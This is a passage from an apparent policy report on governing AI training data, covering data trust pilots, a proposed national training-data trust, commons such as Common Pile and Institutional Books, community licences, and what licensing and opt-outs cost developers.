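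### Brixham, Scotland and the million opt-outs

Lawrence and Delacroix developed their own version of the data trust through the Data Trusts Initiative, which received a donation from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The initiative announced its first two pilots in March 2022 (Gardner, 2022). In one, two architects set out to help residents of Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, decide together how to use local data on matters such as health, the environment and planning. The project does not appear to have published results or put any data under trustees.

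The Born in Scotland pilot joined a study of pregnancies and the children born from them to test how participants, including young people, could have a say over the use of their health and social records. The University of Edinburgh's *Born in Scotland Data Trust* describes a trust that would pool participants' legal rights and let trustees decide on their behalf. The University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* lists a blog, an animation and an infographic from 2023 as the pilot's results. These may have helped people understand the idea, but they don't show whether trustees could manage the study's data.

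The General Practice Data Trust pilot followed a mass opt-out by patients. In 2021 the National Health Service (NHS) in England announced that it would collect family doctors' records for research and planning unless patients opted out. More than a million opted out within a month, and the NHS paused the programme. By January 2023 it had set no date for resuming, according to Devaney (2023), who led the pilot.

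The opt-outs show that people can have a great deal of power over data when they refuse together, even without a trust to organise them. Patients had an advantage that most authors lack, because the NHS could not get the same records elsewhere and had to answer to the public. The opt-outs also made the remaining records less representative, because rates ranged from 4% in the north-east of England and Yorkshire to 7% in London, and people in their thirties were the most likely to opt out.

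Redhead and colleagues surveyed 184 patients and 86 family doctors, interviewed 18 people and held two focus groups with 22 participants. The researchers did not aim to set up a working trust. Most participants were happy to help medical research but suspicious of private companies and of anyone who would profit from their records. They generally liked the idea of a trust, although some feared "a compliant board of trustees". The researchers recruited the focus groups through a patients' newsletter, and at least ten members had some professional, voluntary or similar connection with health or care, so the groups probably knew more about the subject than most patients.

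The team proposed a charity whose members could elect and remove trustees. A committee could approve researchers and charge companies more than universities. This would address several of the participants' concerns, but the charity would serve the public, not only the patients who contributed records. Trustees might therefore approve a use that helped many future patients even if most contributors disliked it. Delacroix and Lawrence instead describe trustees who owe undivided loyalty to data subjects.

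The pilot did not test how a trust would work in practice. Thousands of GP practices control the records, and each would have to agree to deal with the trust. No patient who had opted out opted back in through a trust.

### What practitioners reported

The GPAI report also includes a 2021 survey by the ODI and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation. The 45 respondents were building data trusts or similar bodies, or working on related subjects. Most projects were less than five years old or had not started operating, and many of the early ones relied on grants.

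GPAI had listed six functions of a data trust, such as pooling data, negotiating its use and preventing misuse. The projects typically reported performing four or five. The role of the trustee was the hardest to put into practice, and it is what distinguishes a data trust from an ordinary data-sharing scheme. Respondents were optimistic about the idea, as people who have chosen to work on data trusts are likely to be.

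Cost deters some organisations from setting up a data trust. The team behind CReDo, a British project on the climate resilience of infrastructure, did not consider a trust because it lacked the legal budget and time, according to Digital Twin Hub's *What have we learned?*.

### Fifteen choirs

The Serpentine gallery in London did produce training data. For *The Call*, a 2024 exhibition by the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst, 15 UK choirs helped make a dataset specifically for training AI. Serpentine appointed a data steward and worked out rules with legal advisers. Outside partners could then train their models on the recordings.

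Perry and colleagues credit the project with obtaining the choirs' consent to the training, but point out that the singers do not decide who may adapt the resulting model, on what terms it circulates, or what happens to it after the exhibition. Similarly, the TRANSFER artists can withdraw a work from their archive but not from a model already trained on it. Perry and colleagues want creative communities to govern the models as well as the data.

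Consent was relatively easy to organise because the choirs made the recordings for this purpose and knew which artists would use them. A developer that wanted choral music could have used other recordings, so the project did not test whether trustees can bargain with a company that doesn't need theirs. It also did not test what a choir could obtain if it changed its mind.

### A national trust for training data

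All these projects were tiny compared with a frontier model's training data. Suppose a voluntary trust recruited 125,000 people, the number of writers behind the UK's planned collective licence, and each contributed 40 essays of 1,500 tokens. The trust would hold 7.5 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the training data Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5. If every member contributed ten novels instead, the share would still be under 2%.

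Chan and colleagues avoid the need to recruit people by starting with data from the web. Their proposal concerns foundation models, which are general-purpose models that can be built into many other systems. The trust would be a national public body in a country with a large AI industry, such as the United States or the United Kingdom. Its board would represent different parts of society and report regularly to the legislature. They leave the rest of its constitution for later, including the important question of who appoints the board.

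The trust would collect pages continuously, perhaps beginning with Common Crawl's archive, and document what it kept and why. A panel of experts from several fields would supervise the removal of hazardous material. If a website forbids scraping or its users have chosen restrictive licences, the trust would invite the users to opt in.

Some of the most valuable data is not on the open web. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies such as Google and Meta could offer users the option to transfer their data to the trust, or that a government could make the transfer compulsory. They prefer public control through a trust to private control under terms that few people read. But a compulsory transfer would take away the individual choice that most of the pilots tried to strengthen. People who rate models' answers could also place their ratings in the trust, which would give them more bargaining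 power with the companies that hire them.

Commercial developers would then sign a contract to use only the trust's data, and the trust would run technical tests to check compliance. In return, developers would pay the trust a share of their revenue. The money could support artists whose work the models were trained on, or people who had lost their jobs to AI. If a developer earned $20 billion a year and the rate were 2%, the trust would receive $400 million. Divided among all Americans, that is a little over $1 each, so grants to particular groups would probably do more good than a dividend.

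The trust could also impose conditions that a collecting society has little reason to ask for. It could require regular audits by both the developer's own staff and outsiders. To make it harder to flood the web with poor text, it could also require that customers use a model only through the developer's servers, with rate limits. A developer that broke the terms would risk losing access to future data.

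That threat works only if developers need the trust. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping infeasible, partly because researchers and archives also scrape. So a developer could refuse the contract and collect the same pages itself, unless regulation or some benefit gave it a reason to sign. They also expect the trust to lose leverage if models learn well from synthetic data, which is one of their arguments for setting it up early.

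Copyright makes this worse. Chan and colleagues want the trust to obey copyright law when it scrapes. The trust would then face the same problem as a collecting society. If courts find fair use, developers will have little reason to pay, and if they don't, the trust will need permission from the same scattered authors. The trust might also have a weaker defence than a developer, because it would supply whole works to paying customers. Judge Alsup accepted Anthropic's scanning of books partly because the company did not distribute the scans. A legislature could solve this by giving the trust a right to license everything, but authors would then lose their right to refuse, as they would under a statutory licence.

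Such a law would need a lot of political support. In 2023 Chan and colleagues were encouraged by the public attention to ChatGPT and by artists' lawsuit against Stability AI. Since then, Spain and India have backed away from much smaller licensing schemes. A trust with power over users' emails and search histories would face at least as much opposition.

### Who would control the trustees?

Chan and colleagues expect AI companies to try to influence the trust by lobbying the government, corrupting board members or buying off people who hold data. They suggest strict rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of the board's funding and regular reviews by independent groups. These measures would help against bribery but do less about financial dependence. If three or four developers supplied most of the trust's income, its trustees would have a reason to be lenient with the largest one even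 if nobody broke a rule.

Governments could also misuse the trust. Chan and colleagues imagine a government that wants private data for an intelligence agency's model, or that presses the trustees to remove embarrassing facts from the training data. They propose making the trust independent, like a central bank, and funding it with a share of the royalties. This would make it less dependent on ministers but more dependent on developers. People can also judge a central bank partly by the inflation rate, but there is no similar measure of the public interest in training data. And if ministers or developers captured a single national trust, the public would have no better one to move to, unlike under Delacroix and Lawrence's plan.

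Some proposed data trusts would have little independence. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose Harnessing Data for Health* calls for a National Data Trust that the government and the NHS would control as majority owners, with industry partners also investing.

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq also gives the state the central role in *The Public Trust in Data* (2021), but he bases it on an old legal duty. Under the public trust doctrine, American states hold certain resources, such as the land beneath navigable waters, for the public's benefit. In 1892 the Supreme Court let Illinois take back a large part of Chicago's harbour bed that the state had granted to a railway company, because a state could not give up control of such a resource. Huq proposes that states and cities hold their residents' location records and other personal data in a similar way. They could let companies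 use the data when this would benefit the public broadly and not only a few firms.

Huq's version has a firmer basis for challenging a bad deal because courts already know the doctrine, though they would have to extend it from land and water to information. It offers less protection against a government that wants the data for itself, because the government is the trustee. It also suits some kinds of data much better than others. A city can set conditions on the sensors in its own streets, but copies of the baker's essay may sit on servers in several countries, and a developer can take any of them.

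## What is a training-data commons, and what has been built?

The members of a data commons make its rules themselves instead of leaving the decisions to trustees. Most large datasets called commons lack such rules and are open for anyone to take.

The distinction goes back to 1968, when the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders use it, and one more cow earns its owner $100 but does $150 of damage to the grass. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, or $15, so he gains $85 by adding the cow, even though the group as a whole loses $50. Every herder reasons the same way until the grass is gone. Hardin argued that only private ownership or outside force could prevent this.

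The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described *open access*, where nobody can limit what others take. She documented fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had sustained under their own rules, some for centuries. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies her analysis to AI, including its data and computing power.

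Any crawler that ignores the baker's robots.txt file can copy her essay. If she and other food writers kept a joint archive, voted on who could train on it and cut off developers who broke the terms, the archive would be a commons in Ostrom's sense.

### Why data needs upkeep

Charlotte Hess and Ostrom argued in 2007 that shared knowledge can run down, because people have to store it, check it and document where it came from, and their time and money are limited. Hardin's problem may therefore arise even though a developer that copies an essay leaves the original as it was.

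Checking rights is a large part of building a commons. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, describe "license laundering", in which someone who does not own a work reposts it under an open licence. They left out several well-known sources because they could not trust their licence labels. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, asked the hosting site Hugging Face to remove a dataset of books whose status the uploader had misunderstood because the records were incomplete.

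Hosting costs money too. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI crawlers have put heavy pressure on projects that offer free knowledge, and that some have responded with protections that make access worse for readers. The server gets crowded much like Hardin's pasture, because the crawler's owner gets the whole benefit of each visit while the host pays for the traffic.

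### Ostrom's principles and Harvard's books

Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting commons tend to share. Institutional Books, a collection from Harvard Library, is a useful dataset to test against them because its terms are short and specific. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 public domain volumes, or 242 billion tokens, that Harvard scanned with Google. The Institutional Data Initiative, the Harvard group that prepared the collection, gives the early-access terms on its download page, also titled *Institutional Books 1.0*.

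| Ostrom's principle | Institutional Books under the early-access terms |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Yes: a fixed list of books, and users who accept the terms and give contact details |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits with contributions | Partly: noncommercial use only, but users owe nothing except credit |
| Members can change the rules | No: Harvard may amend them at any time, though it invites comments |
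| Monitors who answer to the members | No provision for inspections |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | None listed |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | No: disputes go to courts in Massachusetts |
| Outside authorities accept the group's right to organise | Yes for Harvard, which sets terms by contract; users have no organisation |
| Local groups nested within larger ones | Early: Harvard is working with other institutions on shared norms |

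The authors can hardly take part, since about 60% of the scanned collection dates from 1820 to 1920. The community would therefore have to consist of libraries, researchers and developers, but for now only Harvard has a decisive say. A user who dislikes a change in the terms can object by email or stop using the books.

Harvard can also do little to enforce its terms. The books are out of copyright, so it relies on a contract, which would not bind a developer that downloaded a leaked copy.

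### What has been built

| Project | Contents | Terms | Latest state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Pile | 7.6 terabytes of text, 1.8 after filtering | Public domain and open licences | Version 0.1, June 2025 |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion tokens | Public domain and open licences | Described in June 2025 |
| Institutional Books | 983,000 books | Noncommercial in early access | Annotated version, August 2026 |
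| Mozilla Data Collective | Over 600 datasets | Each provider chooses | Separate British company, May 2026 |
| CommonsDB | Over 700,000 statements about rights | A registry, not a collection of works | Working prototype, early 2026 |
| European Books Data Commons | Public domain books, not yet pooled | None in force | Published outline |

The Common Pile draws on 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, code and Wikipedia. Kandpal's team accepted only licences that let anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, which rules out "noncommercial" and "no derivatives" licences. For web pages, the team searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything on the site. The baker could put an open licence on her essay and still be left out, because the team checked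 only the largest sites and hers is small.

Langlais and colleagues, mostly at the French company Pleias, built Common Corpus from sources that web crawls tend to miss, such as old newspapers, company filings and court documents. It has at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages. Kandpal and colleagues object that Common Corpus takes research papers from a catalogue with unreliable licence information and lacks complete licence records for some sources. Langlais's team says it recorded the licence and web address for the vast majority of the corpus. A cautious developer would probably recheck the research papers' licences.

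Anyone may download either collection, and the teams that built them chose what went in. By Ostrom's definition, both are closer to open access than to a governed commons.

*Institutional Books* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of Harvard's collection that labels duplicate passages, languages and front matter so that users can decide what to remove. Standard cleaning software often keeps only English, which would discard half the collection. One step in preparing the new version, scoring how predictable each of 1.39 billion paragraphs is, takes months of dedicated processor time. Several developers have already used the books, which supplied 97.7% of the 54 billion training tokens for TypewriterLM, a model of English from before 1913.

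Mozilla Data Collective gives dataset providers control over their data. The Mozilla Foundation (2026) reported that more than 190 organisations had shared data in over 300 languages, including oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon. Providers can approve each request for access, and the platform planned to let them charge. They can use a Creative Commons licence or write their own. Mozilla Data Collective suggests that they can also govern a dataset as a cooperative or a trust.

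Mozilla sets the platform's rules. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025) allowed Mozilla to change most of the terms at its sole discretion and suspend users who broke them. This makes the platform more like a marketplace that can host commons than a commons itself. Whether the people who recorded their voices have any say depends on the organisation that uploads the recordings.

CommonsDB, a registry funded by the European Commission, addresses false licence labels. It computes a fingerprint from a file's contents and looks up what others have declared about the work, so it can identify a photograph even after someone has removed the photographer's details. It still depends on those declarations being accurate. CommonsDB covers works that anyone may use, whereas China's registers record which company may control a dataset. The *annual report 2025* of Open Future, the European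 think tank that coordinates CommonsDB, also describes talks with major European libraries about pooling their digitised public domain books. The talks produced an outline for a European Books Data Commons, but no shared collection yet.

An American plan is at a similar stage. Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* recommends that research libraries offer books data to academic and non-profit researchers through an existing service such as HathiTrust, a shared digital library. The organisers spent more than a year on the plan and are now looking for money to carry it out.

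### How good are models trained on open text?

Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion weights each, both called Comma, on a filtered version of the Common Pile. They compared these with other models of about the same size on 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding.

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | June 2025 | 1 trillion | 54.7 |
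| Llama 1 7B | February 2023 | 1 trillion | 53.4 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | June 2025 | 2 trillion | 57.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 55.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 71.3 |

The Comma models slightly beat Meta's Llama models, which were about two years older and were trained on the same number of tokens. The Comma models were far behind Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which was much smaller than the frontier models of its time.

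The comparison with Llama makes open text look somewhat better than it is, because training methods had improved in those two years. In a smaller experiment, Kandpal's team isolated the effect of the data by training otherwise identical models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered crawl of the ordinary web, averaged 43.7, compared with 40.8 for Comma's dataset and 37.6 for Common Corpus, which is multilingual and so was at a disadvantage on tests in English. At this scale, using only open text lowered the average score by about three points.

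Comma did better than Llama 1 on coding and academic questions but much worse on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue. It scored 62.6 on HellaSwag, against 76.2 for Llama 1. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that performance on this test depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has little of this kind of text, which includes the sourdough essay.

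Quantity is a larger problem. At the team's ratio of about four bytes per token, the filtered Common Pile holds roughly 460 billion tokens. Training on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did, would take nearly 80 passes through it. Training the 2-trillion-token Comma model already involved repeating some sources up to 16 times, which tends to bring diminishing returns. But the supply is growing. About half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later.

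Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on Common Corpus and found them comparable to others of their size. The larger, with 1.2 billion weights, nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B, from March 2025, on a test of grammar in many languages (79.7% against 79.9%). It did only slightly better than guessing on two tests of everyday reasoning, scoring 52.6% and 54.1% where guessing would score 50%. Gemma scored about 59% on both. Langlais's team accepts that the corpus alone is only large enough for small models.

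### Community licences and preference signals

An open licence lets everyone use a work, including companies the work's makers distrust. Some communities want narrower terms. The CARE principles for Indigenous data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) give rights to a people as well as to individuals.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, wrote the Kaitiakitanga (guardianship) licence for its Māori-language data. Te Hiku acts as the data's guardian, decides who may use it, and expects the benefits to return to Māori. A company needs Te Hiku's permission to use the recordings in a speech product that it sells back to the people who made them.

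Such a licence covers only the recordings its guardian holds. OpenAI's speech model Whisper, released in 2022, learned some te reo Māori from audio on the web. A community can therefore control its best recordings and still have no say over a product that uses its language.

Mozilla says 750,000 people have contributed to Common Voice, its collection of donated speech. The existing datasets remain under CC0, a tool for giving up copyright as far as the law allows. If a group of speakers later wanted a licence like Te Hiku's, they could apply it to new recordings but could not withdraw CC0 from the old ones.

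*Preference signals* are less demanding than licences. In June 2025 Creative Commons, the non-profit that publishes the CC licences, proposed a set called CC signals. The steward of a collection could use them to ask developers to give credit, support the collection, support the wider commons, or release the resulting system openly. Compliance would depend largely on custom and public pressure.

Crawlers also have to be able to read a request. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has been drafting a common vocabulary for stating preferences about AI use. Paul Keller of Open Future became one of the editors in April 2025. Open Future describes the discussions as dominated by large technology and publishing companies. A shared vocabulary would stop developers from claiming they could not understand an opt-out. It would matter most in the EU,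 where an opt-out has legal force.

### Does a licence follow the data into a model?

Many pages on Wikipedia and similar sites carry a *share-alike* licence, under which anyone who distributes an adapted version must offer it on the same terms. If a trained model counts as an adaptation, a company that trained on Wikipedia and released the model might have to give back to the commons by letting everyone else reuse the model.

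Dataset builders disagree about whether a model is a derivative work of its training data. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), on a Dutch collection, assumes that it is and leaves out share-alike text so that developers can use the data commercially. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), on a Tamil model, takes the opposite position but calls the question unsettled. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes two models. The first was trained on articles that included restricted ones and was kept private, while the second was released after final training that used only permissively licensed articles.

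Two share-alike sources in the Common Pile, Stack Exchange and the Wikimedia sites, supplied about 22% of Comma's main training mix. The Munich ruling on song lyrics gives the strict view some support, but only for passages a model has memorised.

If US courts settled on treating AI training as fair use, share-alike terms would lose most of their force there, as would paid licences. Supporters of the commons therefore have an interest in strong copyright, which many of them have spent years trying to limit.

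### Free-riding by large companies

In *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, a 2024 white paper for Open Future, Tarkowski and Warso call the central difficulty the "Paradox of Open". Sharing can weaken concentrated power, but it can also strengthen it, because the companies with the most money and computers gain the most from free material. They propose a range of access rules. For example, Wikipedia can stay open to all, while UK Biobank lets only approved researchers use its medical data.

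Restricted access works best when a developer cannot get the data elsewhere. A company that wants oral histories in Mada may have to accept the provider's terms. But a developer with enough money can get old books without using a library's scans. Anthropic bought and scanned millions of printed books for itself, which a start-up or university could not afford to do. A noncommercial rule on a library's scans may therefore hold back a small company more than a frontier developer.

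Some restrictions come from earlier deals. HathiTrust's *Requesting and Using Research Datasets* explains that researchers can use volumes digitised by Google only for scholarly, noncommercial purposes, and only after their institution has signed an agreement with Google. Google, which paid to scan the books that libraries supplied, helped set these terms.

Tarkowski and Warso also want ways to return value to the commons. Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and the trading firm Jane Street gave the Harvard team unrestricted funding, and two developers of talkie-1930, a model trained partly on the books, suggested improvements that went into the new version. These voluntary contributions are useful, but they can stop at any time.

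Mozilla plans to pass the full price of a dataset to its provider and charge downloaders an additional 5% fee. The Mozilla Foundation had spent $5 million on the platform by May 2026. Recovering that amount from fees would take $100 million in dataset sales, so the platform will probably depend on grants for some time.

### Open in name only

A dataset's licence may cover the collection but not the works in it. Kandpal and colleagues give the example of Dolma, a large collection from the Allen Institute for AI, whose open licence applies to the compilation while each document's author keeps the copyright. Tarkowski and Warso nevertheless cite Dolma as a dataset that follows commons principles, because they judge how its makers manage the collection. For a developer worried about lawsuits, it is more useful to check the rights in the individual documents, as Kandpal and colleagues do.

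The label "open source" can also cover models whose data is only partly open. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) presents Soofi S, which meets the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Its developers publish an exact account of their sources but say they cannot share one commercial corpus, which supplied 1.3% of the tokens in the first phase of training. More importantly, much of the remaining data comes from web collections that NVIDIA prepared. Anyone can download these collections, but the people who wrote the pages may not have agreed.

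### Dependence on other people's computers

A community that controls its data still needs processors to train a model. Pleias used 23,040 processor-hours for its model with 1.2 billion weights. The cluster that trained Olmo 3's largest model ran for about 1.4 million processor-hours, roughly 60 times as many, and frontier models need far more. A French public supercomputer and two cloud companies helped store and process Common Corpus.

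Some open datasets also contain text processed by models that were trained on material without open licences. Langlais's team corrected scanning errors with a tool, based on Meta's Llama 3, that can rewrite badly damaged passages. Kandpal's team excluded text written by language models but used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe more than a million YouTube videos.

Open Future proposes public funding and wants governments to treat AI as public infrastructure, with open access, public goals and public control. Garrido-Merchán points to existing programmes in the United States and Europe that give researchers time on publicly funded computers. BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained an openly licensed language model this way. Public funding would reduce dependence on technology companies, but a commons that relied on a yearly grant would have to satisfy whoever approved the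 grant.

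## Who could train a frontier model under each arrangement?

Today a developer can take most of its text from the open web without paying, so the price of computing limits who trains frontier models more than the price of data does. Giving owners a right to refuse or charge for the use of their work would add a second cost. Whether that would shut any developers out depends mostly on how owners charge and how well developers can manage without their work.

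### What developers pay now

Most known prices come from press reports about large publishers and platforms. News Corp, owner of the Wall Street Journal, signed a five-year deal with OpenAI in 2024. TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal* values it at more than $250 million. News Corp's later deal with Meta is worth up to $50 million a year for at least three years. Meta can train on the archives and use current articles in its products, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp*.

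Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, nearly 1% of the newspaper's 2024 revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon* reports that the deal covers both training and article summaries on Alexa. Asianet Newsable reported that Reddit gets about $60 million a year from Google and an estimated $70 million from OpenAI, and that both deals were due for renewal in 2026.

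News Corp and Reddit each sold to two competing developers, so these deals did not shut rivals out by contract. But the price can still shut out a newcomer, which would owe $130 million a year to buy from News Corp, the Times and Reddit at roughly these rates.

Many deals also cover other uses, so it is hard to tell how much of the money is for training. Rob Kelly, a former magazine licensing executive, has logged 99 deals. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he estimates that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50% of them, whereas the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included it. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a deal can include training without emphasizing it, but he sees the money moving toward retrieval.

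Retrieval is also easier to meter than training, because nobody can count how often a model draws on an article it was trained on. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the British newspaper group Reach has a usage-based deal with Amazon. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) describes a new collective that pays publishers for content in AI search. The difficulty of metering training probably helps to explain why some deals have a fixed price. An executive at the magazine publisher People Inc. called its agreement with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026).

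More developers are paying for content. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had long relied on fair use, signed a deal with the Associated Press. But the publicized prices are a poor guide to what smaller owners could charge. In AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026), Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, calls News Corp's deal with OpenAI an exception.

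### The cost of paying every author

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write a model's training text from scratch. It assumes that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with no time to think or edit, and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to $2.14 per thousand words, or about $150 for a 70,000-word novel.

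Kandpal and Raffel deliberately chose low figures. Their method prices the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, whereas its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. Even so, for each of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, the text would have cost at least about ten times as much as the training. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, which was unusually cheap to train. They also compared the cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten companies. Eight would have owed more than 10% of their revenue, and three of those more than all of it.

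At about three-quarters of a word per token, the 10 trillion tokens that Anthropic reports for Claude Opus 5 would cost $16 billion. The baker would get about $2.40 for her sourdough essay.

Replacement cost can be far above or below a market price. Web authors have already written their pages, mostly for other reasons, and many might accept much less than a wage to let a developer copy those pages. Several developers could also split the cost, since they can all use the same text. But a medical publisher could hold out for much more than a typist's wages if a developer needed its journals.

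Kandpal and Raffel present their figure as an estimate of what developers owe. They also describe the obvious objection that an engineer who learns a programming language from a free blog post and wins a promotion owes the blogger nothing. They accept that if developers had to pay upfront at these rates, only the wealthiest companies could afford to train models, and they suggest exploring royalties instead.

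### A flat fee or a share of revenue

Suppose one developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and another has $20 million. A licensing body could charge each of them 1% of revenue or a flat $50 million a year, the most that Meta would pay News Corp.

| | Developer earning $20 billion | Developer earning $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $50 million | 0.25% of revenue | 250% of revenue |
| Royalty of 1% | $200 million | $200,000 |
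| Works the royalty would cover at $3,000 each | About 67,000 | About 67 |

The large developer could easily afford the flat fee, but the small one could not afford it at all. The fee is also cheaper than the royalty for any company that earns more than $5 billion, so a large developer has good reason to insist on it even if it does not want to keep competitors out. Rightsholders would collect about four times as much from the royalty, but they would need a law or a lot of bargaining power to make the large developer agree to it.

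Royalties have problems too. Thirty separate licences at 1% each would take 30% of a developer's revenue, so one rate would have to cover a large pool of works. Google earns most of its money from advertising and would dispute how much of that revenue came from its models. A start-up with no revenue would pay nothing at first, which makes entry easier but leaves authors unpaid if the company fails. A minimum payment would protect authors, but one of $5 million would take a quarter of the smaller developer's revenue.

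The last row of the table uses the *Bartz* settlement's figure of about $3,000 a work, which is not a market price. The settlement resolved claims over past piracy under the threat of statutory damages, and it set the same amount for a bestseller and a forgotten manual. A developer that can buy a second-hand copy and scan it, as Judge Alsup allowed, has little reason to pay the copyright owner of an ordinary novel $3,000 for permission.

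### What refusal costs a developer

An owner who refuses to allow training on their work has bargaining power only if the model is noticeably worse without it. Many websites now use robots.txt to block some AI crawlers but not others. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that, of the sites that blocked any of the AI organisations studied, 91.5% blocked OpenAI and 83.4% blocked Common Crawl. These sites often did not block Google, Cohere or Meta. Blocking Common Crawl probably does the most harm to universities and non-profits, which rely on its archive because they have no large crawler of their own.

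Many refusals also come too late. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examines the source websites of a large image dataset drawn from Common Crawl's archive. About 353,000 of their robots.txt files name Common Crawl's crawler. The crawler obeys such files, so many owners probably added the instruction after it had copied their pages.

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tested what a developer would lose by honouring websites' opt-outs from AI crawling. The researchers took a filtered web collection and removed every site that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut 8% of the tokens. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on each version, using 100 billion tokens for each model. The model that respected the opt-outs averaged 42.8 on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, against 42.5 for the other. A model trained with a further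 1,158 news publishers removed averaged 42.6.

These tests could easily miss a small loss. Both models scored about 20% on a test with five possible answers, which is no better than guessing. The opt-out model's lead also comes from a single test, and across the other nine it was 0.3 points behind.

Fan and colleagues found that the opt-out model was worse at facts from tables and lists, and at spotting false statements written to mislead it. In a longer run of 1.7 trillion tokens, adding the blocked medical sites back near the end raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0.

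News mattered less, partly because other sites republish it. Honouring the opt-outs reduced the share of documents containing a long New York Times passage by only about a quarter. Fan and colleagues could not afford to test larger models, so it is unknown how much honouring opt-outs would weaken a frontier model. The effect may be greater, because frontier developers compete on the hard medical and scientific questions for which blocked sites seem to matter most.

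A rightsholder's refusal should matter more in a small language, because the web has less text in it. Norway's government asked its National Library to measure what books and newspapers add to a model, so that the government could consider a compensation scheme for authors. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) got the rightsholders' consent and trained 17 models with 7 billion weights each.

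Adding all the publishers' books and newspapers raised the average score by 6.7%. Newspapers alone raised it by 6.4%, while fiction lowered it by 1.4% but made the model's writing more varied. The figures for single collections are a little unreliable because those models trained for 10,000 more steps than the comparison model.

The benefit nearly disappeared when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the amount of data may matter more than its source, or that Mistral may already have learned from similar material. Either way, a refusal to license Norwegian text would do less harm to a developer that already had a strong model than to one starting from scratch.

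After seeing the results, some rightsholders objected to the release of models trained on newspapers they had supplied under older agreements. The team removed about a billion words and trained replacement models, which got similar scores.

### What the largest developers would keep

A law about new copying would not take away what developers have already collected. In their primer on the economics of generative AI, Cooper and colleagues distinguish the existing stock of online data, much of which the leading developers have already mined, from the flow of new material, which is moving behind paywalls and into private deals. Reddit, for example, has blocked most automated crawlers and restricted the Internet Archive's copies of its pages, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Vargas (2026) reports in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that the site will also test showing its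 content only to logged-in users.

Older companies fetched pages years ago that a start-up can no longer freely collect. Requiring permission for each new training run, and not just for copying, would reduce this advantage. But such a rule would be harder to enforce, because an outsider can see a crawler visit a website but not what a company does with its files.

Companies with popular products also receive new conversations, corrections and ratings every day. Davies reports that Meta's assistant Muse passed 10 million downloads within 40 days of launch. A newcomer has no such data, and licensing books or news would not provide it. Rights over personal data might help if users could take their conversations to a rival, or if a trust could license those conversations to several developers.

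Even if training data were free, developers would still have to pay for processors. Kandpal and Raffel reported in 2025 that the cost of training a leading model was doubling every nine months.

Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* explains why a large developer might agree to pay for data. In its example, an American laboratory risks losing $5 billion in contracts to a rival that has distilled its model. New rules would cost the laboratory $3 billion in payments for data but would stop the rival, so the laboratory would be $2 billion better off. A start-up with no such contracts would have to pay for data and would gain little from the protection.

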